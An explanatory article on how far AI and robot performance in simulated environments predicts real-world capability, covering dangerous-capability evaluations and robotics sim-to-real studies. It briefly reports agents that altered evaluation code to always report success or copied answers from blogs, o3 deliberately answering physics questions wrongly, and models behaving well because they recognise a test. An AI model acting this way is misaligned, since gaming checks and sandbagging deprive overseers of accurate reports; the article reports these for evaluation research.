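# When Capabilities Shown in Simulated Environments Count as Evidence of Real-World Danger

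## What a result in a simulated environment can show

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a company's computers or helping someone make a pathogen. Evaluators rarely have the model do the harmful act itself, because attacking a working hospital network would be a crime and a real pathogen could escape. Instead, they run the model in a simulated environment and then have to decide how much they can infer from the result about the real world.

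In April 2026 a model from the AI company Anthropic became the first to finish The Last Ones, a mock attack on a company network built by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but AISI could not say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones. In December AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two newer models had broken through a better-secured mock network. Concluding that a model could do the same to a real network still requires further argument.

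### The terms

A simulated environment is an artificial setting that stands in for a real one, such as a rendered building for a robot or a set of laboratory problems on a computer. Performance transfers when it carries over from that setting to the real one, as when a drone that learned to fly on a computer then flies through real gates. The reality gap is the difference between simulated and real performance. A robot that completes 90% of its simulated errands and 60% of its real ones has a gap of 30 percentage points.

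Usage varies on this last term. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of the field, reserve "reality gap" for the differences between the two environments and call the difference in scores the performance gap. They define it as

$$G = |J_s(\pi) - J_r(\pi)|$$

where π is a policy (the learned rule by which a robot chooses its next action) and J is the total reward that the policy can expect to earn, with later rewards counting for less, in the simulated environment (s) or the real one (r). Keeping the two gaps apart has a point. No simulator copies the world exactly, and none has to, because a policy that copes with the differences can still transfer. The formula also drops the sign of the difference. An engineer who only wants the two numbers to agree can live with that. Someone judging danger needs the sign, since a simulation that overstates ability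 leads to a false alarm and one that understates it leads to false comfort.

A simulation can be realistic in some respects and not in others. Visual fidelity is how closely it looks like the real setting, for instance whether a rendered kitchen has the right shadows and the camera lens shows glare. Physical fidelity is how closely it reproduces real forces, motion, contact and timing, for instance whether a simulated gripper slips on wet glass as a real one would. Simulators often fall short on physical fidelity. Aljalbout and colleagues note that most treat motors as responding instantly and that few model the battery, whose voltage drops under load and leaves the real robot with less force than the simulated one.

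A simulated environment also has a task structure, meaning the obstacles, information, permitted actions and consequences that decide whether anyone can do the task. In a mock company network, this includes whether there is a security team that can lock out an intruder. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a robotics simulator that counts a part as inserted once it reaches the right depth, although the part would not hold in a real fixture. That test would still reward the wrong thing even if its pictures and physics were excellent. A hacking test has no lighting or friction to get right, so its designers mostly have to reproduce task structure.

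External validity is the degree to which a test result holds outside the conditions of the test. A driving test has it if the people who pass also drive safely in the rain. The idea has entered regulation through the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI). According to the European Commission, this part of the code concerns only the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models. Their evaluations need external validity to count as rigorous, and a company may show it by documenting the test environment, its diversity and how it differs from the real context. This is a sensible start, but a list of differences does not show how much each one matters. The lack of a security team in the test, for example, could matter a great deal or not at all, depending on how easy the attack was to detect.

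### Three claims inside one result

When a model completes a simulated attack, people easily confuse three claims: that the model can do the simulated task, that it could do the real task, and that harm would follow. Each claim needs its own evidence.

Even a claim about how an agent performed on the simulated task can be wrong. For *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read hundreds of logs, the step-by-step records of what AI agents did during tests, and compared their findings with other evaluators' reports. Pass or fail marks alone would not have shown that some hacking agents had found the answers to their exercises in online blogs, or that others had changed the evaluation code so that it always reported success.

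Showing that a model can do the real task as well as the simulated one takes more evidence, as a decision by OpenAI in 2026 illustrates. Under the company's internal rules, a model meets the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can plan and execute new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. The threshold concerns real-world ability, but the evidence had to come from tests. On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its coming model, Astra, had reached the threshold, and it tightened security while it investigated further. By September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold.

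Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a benchmark that asks a model to turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the test material might have been in Astra's training data, so it assembled a new set of 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra did well on those too, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built a complete attack on the browser, which ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a file.

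The expert tests are far better evidence than the benchmark score because the flaws were new and the software was hardened, which left much less to simulate. These tests still leave out the surroundings, such as an owner who watches the machine and can disconnect it. The threshold also says "many", and results on a few targets, however hard, support that breadth only by extrapolation.

The claim about harm requires facts about people and institutions as well as the model. In older safety fields, regulators define risk as the severity of a harm multiplied by its likelihood. US aviation rules, for example, allow failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing no more than about once in a billion flight-hours. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, treating ability as a proxy for risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) objects that this often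 neglects who might attack and what obstacles they would face. A stolen password does less damage at a company with offline backups, and a dangerous DNA design is harder to turn into a living organism when laboratories screen orders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists both measures among the ways a society can reduce the harm from attacks.

There is still a case for using capability as a proxy for danger. Nobody has good figures on how many people would try to misuse a given model next year, and a company can at least test what the model does. But the proxy can also underestimate the danger, since a system of modest ability might do a great deal of harm if thousands of people use it against targets with no defences.

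### Success and failure as evidence

A success shows at least that the system can do what the environment required, provided that it did not cheat. Inability is only one of many possible causes of a failure. How much an evaluator can learn about the real world from either result depends on whether the simulation was easier or harder than the real task.

The AISI result shows how a simulation can be easier than a real attack. The mock network had no active defenders and lacked defensive tools that real companies often have. Actions that would have set off an alarm carried no penalty, whereas in a real attack one such action may end the operation. The testers also gave the model access to the network, which a real attacker would have to gain first.

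A simulated environment can also be harder than the real world, in ways that are easier to miss. It may give the model too little time. AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and the model was still making progress as it neared the cap. The environment may also provide poor tools. In the evidence that Kirgis and colleagues collected, errors in using tools accounted for more than half of the failed tasks on some benchmarks, and supplying a missing tool often raised scores by more than 10%. Graders make mistakes as well. A scoring bug led METR, an independent evaluator, to underestimate one of Anthropic's models by 16%.

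Weak elicitation explains much of this. Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out a system's best performance, through better instructions, better tools, more attempts or extra training. Without enough of it, a capable system can look exactly like an incapable one. When Kirgis and colleagues re-examined a benchmark in which agents handle requests from airline customers, they found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had understated performance by nearly 50% on a measure that requires success in all five attempts.

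A model may also fail at a different skill from the one a test is named for. The model that finished AISI's mock company network could not finish Cooling Tower, a companion exercise on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the part with ordinary office computers, before it reached the industrial equipment. The result is therefore almost no evidence of whether the model could attack a power station.

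Success in a simulated environment that is harder than the real world is strong evidence of a real ability, but success in an easier one doesn't settle whether the model has that ability. Failure in an easy environment is reassuring if the testers allowed enough time and tried seriously to elicit the ability. One simulation can be too easy in some ways and too hard in others. For example, a simulated network might have no defenders, which makes an attack too easy, and a tight token limit, which makes it too hard. No fixed discount on the score will correct for both errors.

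### Ability and inclination

What a system can do differs from what it tends to do. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* lists capabilities, such as skill at hacking, separately from propensities, such as a tendency to act without regard for the law. Another heading covers affordances, which include the model's tools and the amount of human oversight. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies this distinction to testing, arguing that a demonstration that a system can complete a task provides little evidence by itself about when the system will attempt it.

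A model's own tendencies matter most when it strays outside its instructions while doing ordinary work. When a criminal directs the model, the criminal supplies the intent, and the model's tendencies matter mainly in whether it refuses. OpenAI plans for these two risks separately, and its tests of Astra show why a model that poses more of one need not pose more of the other. Astra was the more capable hacker of the two models compared, but it was less inclined to go beyond what testers had authorised. The AISI result is evidence only of ability, because the testers had told the model to attack.

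A simulation is probably better evidence of what a model can do than of what it is inclined to do. A model that breaks into a mock network without help has the skill to do so, whether or not it recognised the network as a mock. But a model that behaves well there may have done so because it recognised that it was being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model might also attack a mock network because it treated the exercise as harmless, yet hold back from attacking a real company.

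A model's inclinations can also distort a measurement of its ability. A refusal usually scores the same as a failure. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalized for doing too well on physics questions and so should answer some of them wrongly on purpose.

### Training in simulation and testing in simulation

Robotics has the longest record of comparing simulations with reality, but most of its research examines whether a policy trained in simulation works on a physical robot. AI evaluators instead need to know whether a test score in simulation predicts performance outside it.

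Simulated scores can predict real ones even when performance transfers poorly, and can fail to predict them when it transfers well. Suppose four robots succeed at 90, 80, 70 and 60% of simulated tasks, and at 50, 40, 30 and 20% of real ones. Transfer is poor, but subtracting 40 from each simulated score gives the real score exactly. Now suppose four other robots all score around 90% in simulation and around 85% in reality, in no matching order. Transfer is excellent, but the simulated scores are useless for telling which robot is best. Aljalbout and colleagues therefore measure prediction separately, using the correlation between simulated and real scores across a set of policies. A correlation near 1 means the simulation is a good guide to real performance, and one near 0 means it offers little guidance. They consider a low correlation a problem even if the simulator's policies do well in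 reality on average.

A policy trained for millions of rounds in a simulator can get high scores by exploiting the simulator's errors, such as contact forces that no real object would produce. This should inflate results less for a language model tested in a mock network, because the model has usually had no practice in that particular network, although agents do find shortcuts in graders. Robot engineers often train a policy across many simulations whose properties they vary at random, called domain randomisation, so that it can cope with a world unlike any one of them. When such a policy works on a real robot, much of its success is due to the training method, so the result does not prove that any single simulation was accurate enough to test with.

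The largest difference is that roboticists can check a simulated result against reality. The usual process, as Aljalbout and colleagues describe it, ends with running the policy on the real machine, adjusting the simulation and training again. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) recommends a similar approach for AI agents inside a company, with tests in stages that each add a little more exposure to real consequences. This works for an agent that processes invoices but not for a pathogen, because the last stage would be the harm that the test exists to prevent.

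*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a partial check on whether a harmless task can stand in for a dangerous one. Researchers would place tasks on a scale of similarity and test whether scores on one harmless task predict scores on other harmless tasks nearby. Only a task that passed could be used as a stand-in. The paper suggests requiring the predictions to explain more than a quarter of the variation in scores on new tasks, which could leave almost three quarters unexplained. Evaluators would still have to extrapolate from the nearest harmless task to the dangerous one. They would also have to extrapolate to new models, because they mostly care about systems more capable than any included in the comparison.

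## Indoor robots: realistic images and detailed physics

Robots that navigate buildings give some of the cleanest comparisons between simulated and real performance. Their mistakes do little harm, since a robot that takes a wrong turn typically just bumps into furniture and has to be restarted. Researchers can also scan a building with a 3D camera and load the copy into a simulator, so that the robot faces the same walls and furniture in simulation and in reality.

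### One room and its copy

The 2019 Habitat Challenge, a competition for navigation software, ranked entrants only on their performance in Habitat, a simulator from Facebook's AI researchers that renders scans of real buildings. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) tested whether such a ranking would hold on a physical robot. In the competition's task, a robot is given the coordinates of a goal and must reach it in a place it has never seen. In their version, the robot can turn 30 degrees, roll forward 25 centimetres or stop, and it succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the goal.

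Researchers arranged tall cardboard boxes in a 6.5 by 10 metre laboratory, in three layouts of increasing difficulty, and scanned each layout. They then tested nine policies that had been trained in simulation on other buildings. Each policy ran five routes per layout, three times per route, both on a small wheeled robot called the LoCoBot and in the scanned copy. This produced 405 real runs, which took 40.5 hours, and 405 simulated ones. Experiments that put the same systems through the same tasks in both settings are called paired trials.

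Kadian and colleagues argue that a simulator should earn trust by how well it predicts real scores, which they call its predictivity, more than by how realistic it looks. They introduced the correlation that Aljalbout and colleagues later used, under the name sim-versus-real correlation coefficient, or SRCC. If policy *i* scores $s_i$ in simulation and $r_i$ in reality, and a bar marks the average over all *n* policies, then

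$$\text{SRCC} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\bar{s})(r_i-\bar{r})}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\bar{s})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-\bar{r})^2}}$$

The numerator is large when the policies that score above average in simulation also score above average in reality. The denominator scales the result to lie between −1 and 1.

Under settings close to the competition's, the correlation between success in simulation and success on the real robot was 0.18, so simulated success accounted for only about 3% (0.18 squared) of the variation in real success. All but one of the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, which left little room to tell which were better, while their success rates on the robot varied widely.

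A second measure, success weighted by path length (SPL), left more room for policies to differ. It gives a failed run zero and a successful run the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route the robot took. The correlation between simulated and real SPL was 0.603, and the simulation put 9 of the 36 possible pairs of policies in the wrong order. Three policies that scored 0.80 or 0.81 in simulation scored 0.74, 0.61 and 0.58 on the robot.

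### Sliding along walls

The main cause was the way Habitat handled collisions. When a simulated robot drove into a wall at an angle, it slid along the wall, as characters do in many video games to make steering easier for the player. A real LoCoBot has bump sensors that stop it on contact. Sliding let a policy take shortcuts by driving straight at an obstacle and slipping around it. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line between its start and end points, even if that line passed through a wall, so a slide could be measured as shorter than the shortest route a real robot could take.

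Kadian and colleagues blame the low correlation largely on policies that had learned to exploit sliding. Their list of training settings suggests a slightly different explanation, because only three of the nine policies had trained with sliding switched on. The other six could not have learned to exploit it in training, but the original test settings still let them slide along walls they hit. One of these six, a camera-only policy, had an SPL of 0.69 in simulation with sliding on, 0.42 with it off and 0.44 on the robot.

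That distinction matters for tests of AI models. A simulator error can make a task easier and so inflate the score even of a system that has never practised in the simulator. A language model attacking AISI's mock company network, where setting off an alarm carried no penalty, is in a similar position to those six policies.

To find better settings, Kadian and colleagues tried the simulation with sliding on and off and with eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination had no sliding and no movement error. It raised the correlation for success from 0.18 to 0.844 and for SPL from 0.603 to 0.875, and cut the number of misordered pairs from nine to five. The three policies that had looked tied now scored 0.70, 0.64 and 0.44, in the same order as on the robot. The whole simulated test took less than a minute to run.

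This is an impressive improvement, but 0.844 is probably too high. Kadian and colleagues chose the settings that best fitted these nine policies in this one room, and did not then test those settings on new policies or in a new room. With only nine policies, the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.41 to 0.97 for the correlation, without accounting for the search for the best settings. The correlation could also be fragile, since deleting 5% of the triangles that made up the scanned room reduced the correlation by 23%.

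Sliding was a flaw in physical fidelity, but it mattered because it changed the task structure by removing the consequence of hitting a wall. More realistic images would not have exposed it. *Autonomous Embodied Agents* (2025), which also prepares a LoCoBot for the real world, stops the simulated robot from moving forward when it hits something, so that it does not learn tricks that work only in the simulator.

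The best combination also included perfect movement. This is surprising because real wheels slip and real motors overshoot, so a simulation with some movement error should be more realistic. Kadian and colleagues suspect that their error model, which they had taken from the developers of the robot's software, did not match conditions in their laboratory. If so, simulating the wrong errors gave worse predictions than simulating none.

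### Three systems with nearly the same simulated score

The cardboard boxes tested whether a robot could avoid obstacles on the way to a known point. Finding a toilet in a stranger's house also requires recognising objects and guessing where they are likely to be, which puts more weight on what the robot sees. Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, sent a wheeled robot into six homes it had never visited and told it to find a chair, couch, potted plant, toilet, television or bed. They compared three kinds of system over 60 searches each:

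- The classical system builds a map as it goes, marks objects on it and heads for the nearest unexplored area until it spots the target.
- The modular system builds the same map but uses a learned policy to decide where to look next.
- The end-to-end system has no explicit map. One neural network takes in the camera images and other sensor readings and directly chooses each movement.

In simulation, the three systems had similar success rates, with 78% for the classical system, 81% for the modular one and 77% for the end-to-end one. In the real homes, their success rates were 80%, 90% and 23%.

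The 77% and 23% figures belong to different versions of the end-to-end system, so the drop between them needs correcting. Gervet and colleagues built four versions and first tried each one ten times in a real home, which they had also scanned into the simulator. They sent only the version that did best on the real robot to all six homes, and it had scored 48% in simulation. The version that scored 77% in simulation failed all ten of its real searches.

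| System | Simulated benchmark | Simulated copy of one home | The real home (10 searches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, benchmark's camera settings | 77% | 80% | 0% |
| End-to-end, robot's camera settings | 71% | 70% | 0% |
| As above, with object recognition trained on real photographs | 61% | 60% | 10% |
| As above, without the final stage of reinforcement learning | 48% | 50% | 30% |
| Classical | 78% | 80% | 90% |
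| Modular | 81% | 80% | 90% |

Among the end-to-end versions, those with higher simulated scores had lower or equal real ones. The correlation across those four pairs is about −0.97, though with only ten searches per version the exact figure means little. Still, the version with the best simulated score never worked in the home. Training the object recognition on real photographs made the system worse in simulation and better in the home, while reinforcement learning, in which a policy practises by trial and error for reward, did the opposite.

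Gervet and colleagues trace the failure to the images. Habitat's scanned homes look convincing at a glance, but they have smeared textures and missing surfaces, and neural networks are sensitive to such flaws. They measured the effect with software that picks out and labels the objects in a picture. A version trained on simulated images scored 0.45 out of 1 on simulated images and 0.10 on real ones. An end-to-end policy chooses dozens of movements in a row from such images, so its errors build up.

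The modular system avoids most of this because its learned policy receives only an overhead map instead of images. The map marks objects and obstacles on a grid of 5-centimetre squares, and a couch looks the same on it whether the home is real or simulated. Separate software, trained on real photographs, turns images into the map, so the reality gap falls in a part of the system that the designers could train on real data.

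The modular system's success rate rose from 81% in simulation to 90% in real homes, even though the real robot had at most 200 steps to find each object, against 500 in simulation. Flaws in the scans had made the simulation harder. Of the 18.6% of simulated searches that failed, more than half failed because the scan made objects hard to recognise, and most of the rest failed because errors in the scanned floor plan left passages too narrow to plan a path through. Neither problem caused any failures in the real homes. Five of the six real failures came from depth-sensor errors, which mirrors and television screens can cause. The simulation had assumed a perfect depth sensor.

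Even the 81% depends on a manual correction. In 157 of the 1,093 simulated searches, the robot reached a suitable object that the benchmark's labels had left out, and Gervet and colleagues counted these searches as successes. Without this correction, the score would have been 67%.

The simulation was too hard in some respects and too easy in others, and for the modular system these errors partly cancelled out. Such errors can go unnoticed when the two overall scores match closely. Gervet and colleagues found almost no overlap between the causes of failure in simulation and in the real world, so an engineer who used the simulation to decide what to fix would have worked on the wrong problems.

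The comparison also shows that a simulator has no single reality gap. On the same task, Habitat understated one system's real-world performance by 9 points and overstated another's by far more. An evaluator who measured the gap on one AI system and applied it to a system of a different design could be badly wrong in either direction.

Images remain the weak point for robots that rely on only a camera. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) still lists the gap between simulation and reality as a limit on such policies, but notes that photorealistic replicas built from video of the place where the robot will work have narrowed it.

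### Simplified motion on a legged robot

Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) found in *Rethinking Sim2Real* that less detailed physics, unlike poor images, improved how well four-legged robots navigated in the real world. They trained navigation policies in two kinds of simulation. The detailed kind calculated the forces in the robot's leg joints 240 times a second and worked out how its feet met the floor. The simplified kind did not simulate walking. The policy gave a speed and direction once a second, and the simulator moved the whole robot to wherever that would take it, unless something was in the way.

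The researchers then tested the policies on Spot, a commercial robot from Boston Dynamics, in the furnished lobby of an office building that was not used in training. They did 15 real-world runs for each kind of training.

| Training | Success in simulation | Success on the real Spot |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified motion, in Habitat | 93.3% | 100% |
| Detailed physics, in Habitat | 60% | 40% |
| Detailed physics, in iGibson (another simulator) | 20% | 67.7% |

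(The paper prints 67.7%, but ten successes in 15 runs would be 66.7%.) The policies trained on simplified motion also moved far more fluently. On average they needed about 26 commands to finish a run and came within 20 centimetres of an obstacle about three times. The policies trained with detailed physics in Habitat averaged about 108 commands and 41 close approaches.

Truong and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that simplified motion takes much less computing, so a policy can practise more in the same time. In a comparison on a smaller robot, the A1, the simplified simulation gave a policy 500 million steps of experience in three days, while the detailed one gave 50 million in seven. When both policies were tested in the detailed simulation, the one trained only in the simplified simulation scored 12 percentage points higher.

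The second reason is overfitting, which means learning the quirks of the training material along with the skill. Policies trained with detailed physics in one simulator did much worse in the other. One such policy for the A1 succeeded in 49.8% of runs with Habitat's detailed physics and 22.3% with iGibson's, although both simulators use the same physics engine. If a policy does poorly in a second simulator built on the same engine, there is little reason to expect it to do well on a real floor.

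An evaluator should treat these two reasons differently. A simulator's speed affects how much a policy can learn, but an evaluator usually receives a finished system and can test it slowly. Overfitting affects tests as well, because a system will look better in the simulator it trained in than anywhere else.

The iGibson result matters more for judging danger, although the experiment was not about testing. A policy that failed four times out of five in a detailed simulation then succeeded about two times out of three in reality. Anyone who concluded from the simulated failures that the robot could not navigate would have been wrong, and the detailed physics would have made that conclusion seem well founded.

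Boston Dynamics does not publish the software that moves Spot's legs, so Truong and colleagues had to simulate the legs with a different controller. The experiment therefore compared a simple model with a detailed but inaccurate one, and it doesn't show that accurate physics is harmful.

It also depended on that same proprietary software. On the real robot, Boston Dynamics' controller handled the walking, and the policy only set where the robot went. Built-in collision avoidance also stayed on and would intervene if the robot came within 10 centimetres of an obstacle. Simplified motion was good enough in simulation because the controller made the real robot move almost as simply as the simulated one. The simulation did not model legs, so a policy could not have learned to walk in it.

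### Which details robot soccer needed

In *Multi-Robot Collaboration through Reinforcement Learning and Abstract Simulation*, Labiosa and Hanna (2025) trained pairs of small humanoid robots to play soccer together in an even simpler simulation. Their abstract simulator deliberately leaves out most of the real world, though they had to put some details back. Each robot is a rectangle that moves exactly where the policy sends it. Robots cannot collide with each other, and the ball leaves every contact at the same speed. The simulator runs 30 times as fast as a realistic soccer simulator. As with Spot, existing software handled walking and vision on the real robots.

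In the first version of the simulator the robots learned nothing useful. Labiosa and Hanna then found a set of changes that worked, and they checked some of them on the physical robots by undoing one change at a time and training again. Each resulting policy played ten times from each of six starting positions. Added up, their results are:

| Simulator used for training | Real successes out of 60 |
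|---|---|
| All changes included | 50 |
| Robots walk too fast | 37 |
| Robots have their true size | 31 |
| Ball moves predictably when a robot pushes it | 17 |

Two of the changes made the simulator more realistic. Labiosa and Hanna slowed the simulated robots to the walking speed of the real ones and added randomness to the ball's movement when a robot pushes it. The second change mattered most. A real ball that bumps against a plastic foot can go almost anywhere, but without the randomness, policies learned that pushing the ball was a reliable way to score and hardly ever kicked it. This is the same problem as the sliding wall. The randomness stopped policies from depending on the outcome of a push, without requiring an accurate model of a foot meeting a ball. Domain randomisation uses the same idea.

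Other changes made the simulator less realistic and still helped. The simulated robots were about four times their true size, the goals were half as large as the real ones, and a kick took no time, whereas the real robots need about a second. Labiosa and Hanna think the robots learned to keep their distance from one another because of the larger bodies. They also found that too much realism made the game so hard to learn that the robots never learned to work together. The evidence for the goal and kick changes is weaker because they tested those only in a realistic simulator, not on the physical robots.

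These distortions are useful in training but would make a test's results misleading. If the goals in a test are half their real size, the score will understate how often the robot can hit a full-sized one.

*Reinforcement Learning Within the Classical Robotics Stack* (2024) describes an earlier robot-soccer system. The team trained its robots in the abstract simulator for play on most of the field and used the realistic one only for play near the goal, where precision matters most. Training on the whole field in the realistic simulator would have taken weeks for a single robot.

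*Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States* (Deng, Li and Hanna, 2026) gives a general explanation of why some omitted details have to be restored. An abstract simulator maps many real situations onto one simulated situation. If it records only a robot's position and velocity, a humanoid standing firmly and one about to topple after a sharp turn look identical, although they call for different actions. Adjusting the simulator's rules cannot fix this if the rules depend only on the current moment, because the simulator has discarded the information that distinguishes the two cases.

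The robot's recent movements can often supply the missing information. A robot that has just turned sharply is more likely to be unsteady, so Deng and colleagues use a small amount of data from the real robot to correct the simulator based on what the robot has just done. They also tested a policy without a correction. It had trained in a maze as a moving point and learned to cut every corner as tightly as it could. When they gave it the body of a simulated four-legged robot, it immediately crashed at the corners.

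### When the motion has to be right

The strongest evidence against simplifying motion in simulation comes from a faster robot. In *Learning to navigate efficiently and precisely in real environments*, Bono, Poirier and colleagues (2024) wanted a wheeled office robot to drive at up to a metre per second without pausing between decisions. The robot makes three decisions a second while moving, and each takes effect after a delay, so its policy has to predict where the robot will be by then.

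They did not build a full simulation of forces, masses and friction. They treated the robot and its built-in controller as one unit and described how that unit responds to a command. If the robot moves at speed $v_k$ with acceleration $a_k$, and the policy has asked for speed $v^*$, then the acceleration a thirtieth of a second later is

$$a_{k+1} = a_k + \Delta\left[f^2\,(v^* - v_k) - 2\zeta f a_k\right]$$

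where Δ is the thirtieth of a second, *f* sets how strongly the robot reacts to the difference between the speed it has and the speed it should have, and ζ damps the reaction so that it does not overshoot too far. The model has separate values of *f* and ζ for speeding up and slowing down, and for driving and turning. That makes eight numbers, which Bono and colleagues estimated from recordings of the real robot.

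They compared this with two simpler ways of simulating motion. In one, the robot jumps forward 25 centimetres or turns 10 degrees at a time. In the other, it reaches any speed instantly. The real-world test used 20 routes through an office.

| Motion during training | Success in the simulation it trained in | Success in a simulated office with the fitted motion | Success in the real office |
|---|---|---|---|
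| Fixed jumps | 92.7% | 35% | 15% |
| Instant changes of speed | 98.0% | 0% | 20% |
| Fitted model of the robot | 97.4% | 100% | 40% |

Each policy did well in the kind of simulation it had trained in, so those scores would not have helped in choosing between them. Testing all three in simulation with the fitted motion clearly identified the best policy. It ranked the other two in the wrong order, but they differed by only one real success. It also greatly overestimated the best policy's success rate, which was 100% in simulation and 40% in reality. The accurate motion model removed one difference between simulation and reality but left others, including errors in how the robot estimated its own position.

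A 40% success rate is low for an office robot. A conventional planner with a map of the building succeeded on 80% of the same routes, although it hit things more often. NAVER LABS Europe, the laboratory behind this work, later reported near-perfect scores in several buildings in France and Korea, still training only in simulation. Its account, *Out of the box robot navigation and spatial AI*, concludes that "physics clearly matters".

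In that account, the laboratory's robot has a safety feature that slows or stops it near obstacles. The simulator originally left this feature out, and the real robot hesitated at doorways and sometimes turned back because the feature kept overriding its commands. Once the engineers added it to the simulator, the hesitation largely went away. The simulator had been missing a rule about what the robot could do, which is a gap in task structure as much as in physics.

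In the other episode, the policy had learned to ignore the robot's camera and rely on its depth sensors, whose readings look almost the same in simulation and reality. When the engineers forced it to use the camera, it still navigated very well in simulation, but its success on the real robot fell to zero. This agrees with what Gervet and colleagues found, and it suggests that robots trained in simulation succeed partly by avoiding whatever the simulator does badly.

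Much of the apparent disagreement between Truong and Bono about physics comes from differences in what their robots had to do. Spot received one command a second, moved at no more than half a metre per second and had a controller that carried out commands faithfully, so ignoring inertia did little harm. Bono's robot moved up to twice as fast and made decisions while moving, so the same simplification made it hit walls. Both teams benefited from a simple description of motion based on measurements of their own robot. Truong and colleagues took 6,000 measurements of how far Spot's actual speed strayed from the commanded speed and added matching errors to the simplified simulation. Spot still succeeded every time and took more direct routes.

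Kadian's borrowed error model had made predictions worse. Similarly, when Gervet and colleagues trained with Habitat's ready-made model of depth-camera errors, performance on their real robot fell. The important thing seems to be whether someone measured the detail on the machine in question. A designer who adds a generic security team to a mock company network because real companies have one could make the same mistake.

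The more recent *EIDA* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. It used a fast two-dimensional simulator with no legs or contact forces, but fitted the simulator's motion to recordings of a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. It also fitted the speed readings from the robot's sensors, which a policy acts on and which can differ from the true speed. Training took about five minutes. The policy reached its goal without a collision in all 20 real trials, while a policy trained with the simulator's standard motion did so in 4.

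The result fits the idea that a simulator can be crude as long as it gets the robot's response to commands right. But the winning policy also received a short history of its recent speeds, and the baseline did not. At the speeds the robot actually used, the fitted motion model predicted turning better than the standard one but did not consistently predict position better. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the speed history, much as Deng and colleagues' theory would suggest.

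All of these robots had a working controller between the policy and the physical world, and they mostly had to avoid touching things. Truong and colleagues expect that tasks such as handling objects with robotic fingers will still need detailed physics, because those tasks depend on contact. Robot arm tests in *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) are consistent with this. Performance dropped much more from simulation to reality on tasks like hanging up mugs and inserting tubes than on tasks with simple contact and room for error.

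## Robot hands trained in randomised simulations

A robot hand that turns an object in its palm relies constantly on contact, which is one of the things simulators reproduce worst. Bono and Truong could measure how their robots responded to a command, but it is much harder to measure how a rubber fingertip will grip the edge of a plastic block. Domain randomisation deals with that uncertainty by varying the simulation during training, so the policy cannot rely on any one version being accurate.

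### How the method works

1. Choose the properties to vary, such as friction, the object's mass, motor strength or lighting.
2. Give each property a range, usually centred on a measured value or a best guess.
3. At the start of every episode (one attempt at the task), draw a value for each property and run the simulation with those values.
4. Adjust the policy so that it earns more reward on average across all the draws.

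Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, gave the objective in essentially this form:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[J_{\xi}(\pi)\right]$$

Here ξ is one complete set of drawn values, p(ξ) describes the ranges and how often each value comes up, and $J_\xi(\pi)$ is the expected total reward for policy π in the simulation with those values. The policy does not receive ξ as an input.

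Take a made-up hand that holds a block between two fingers. Friction at each finger has to carry half the block's weight, so each finger must press with a force of at least

$$N = \frac{mg}{2\mu}$$

where *m* is the block's mass, *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared and μ is the coefficient of friction. The engineer's best guess is 100 grams and a coefficient of 0.5, which calls for 0.98 newtons. But the mass could be off by 50% and the friction by 30%. To keep the sums short, suppose training uses only the ends of those ranges.

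| Mass | Friction coefficient | Force needed from each finger |
|---|---|---|
| 50 g | 0.65 | 0.38 N |
| 50 g | 0.35 | 0.70 N |
| 150 g | 0.65 | 1.13 N |
| 150 g | 0.35 | 2.10 N |

A policy earns 1 for holding the block, minus 0.1 for each newton of pressure, because a tight grip makes the block harder to turn. It earns nothing if it drops the block. A policy tuned to the best guess presses with 0.98 newtons, holds the block in two of the four simulations and averages 0.45. The randomised policy presses with 2.10 newtons, holds the block in all four and averages 0.79, the best any fixed force can do. The randomised policy avoids dropping the block when the guess is wrong, but if the real block matches the guess exactly, it earns 0.79 where the tuned policy would have earned 0.90.

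### Random pictures and a pushed puck

The early results concerned vision. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to locate simple shapes on a table, using only crude, unrealistic computer-generated pictures. They covered the table, the floor, the robot and every object with random colours, gradients and checker patterns, moved the lights and the camera, and added up to ten irrelevant objects.

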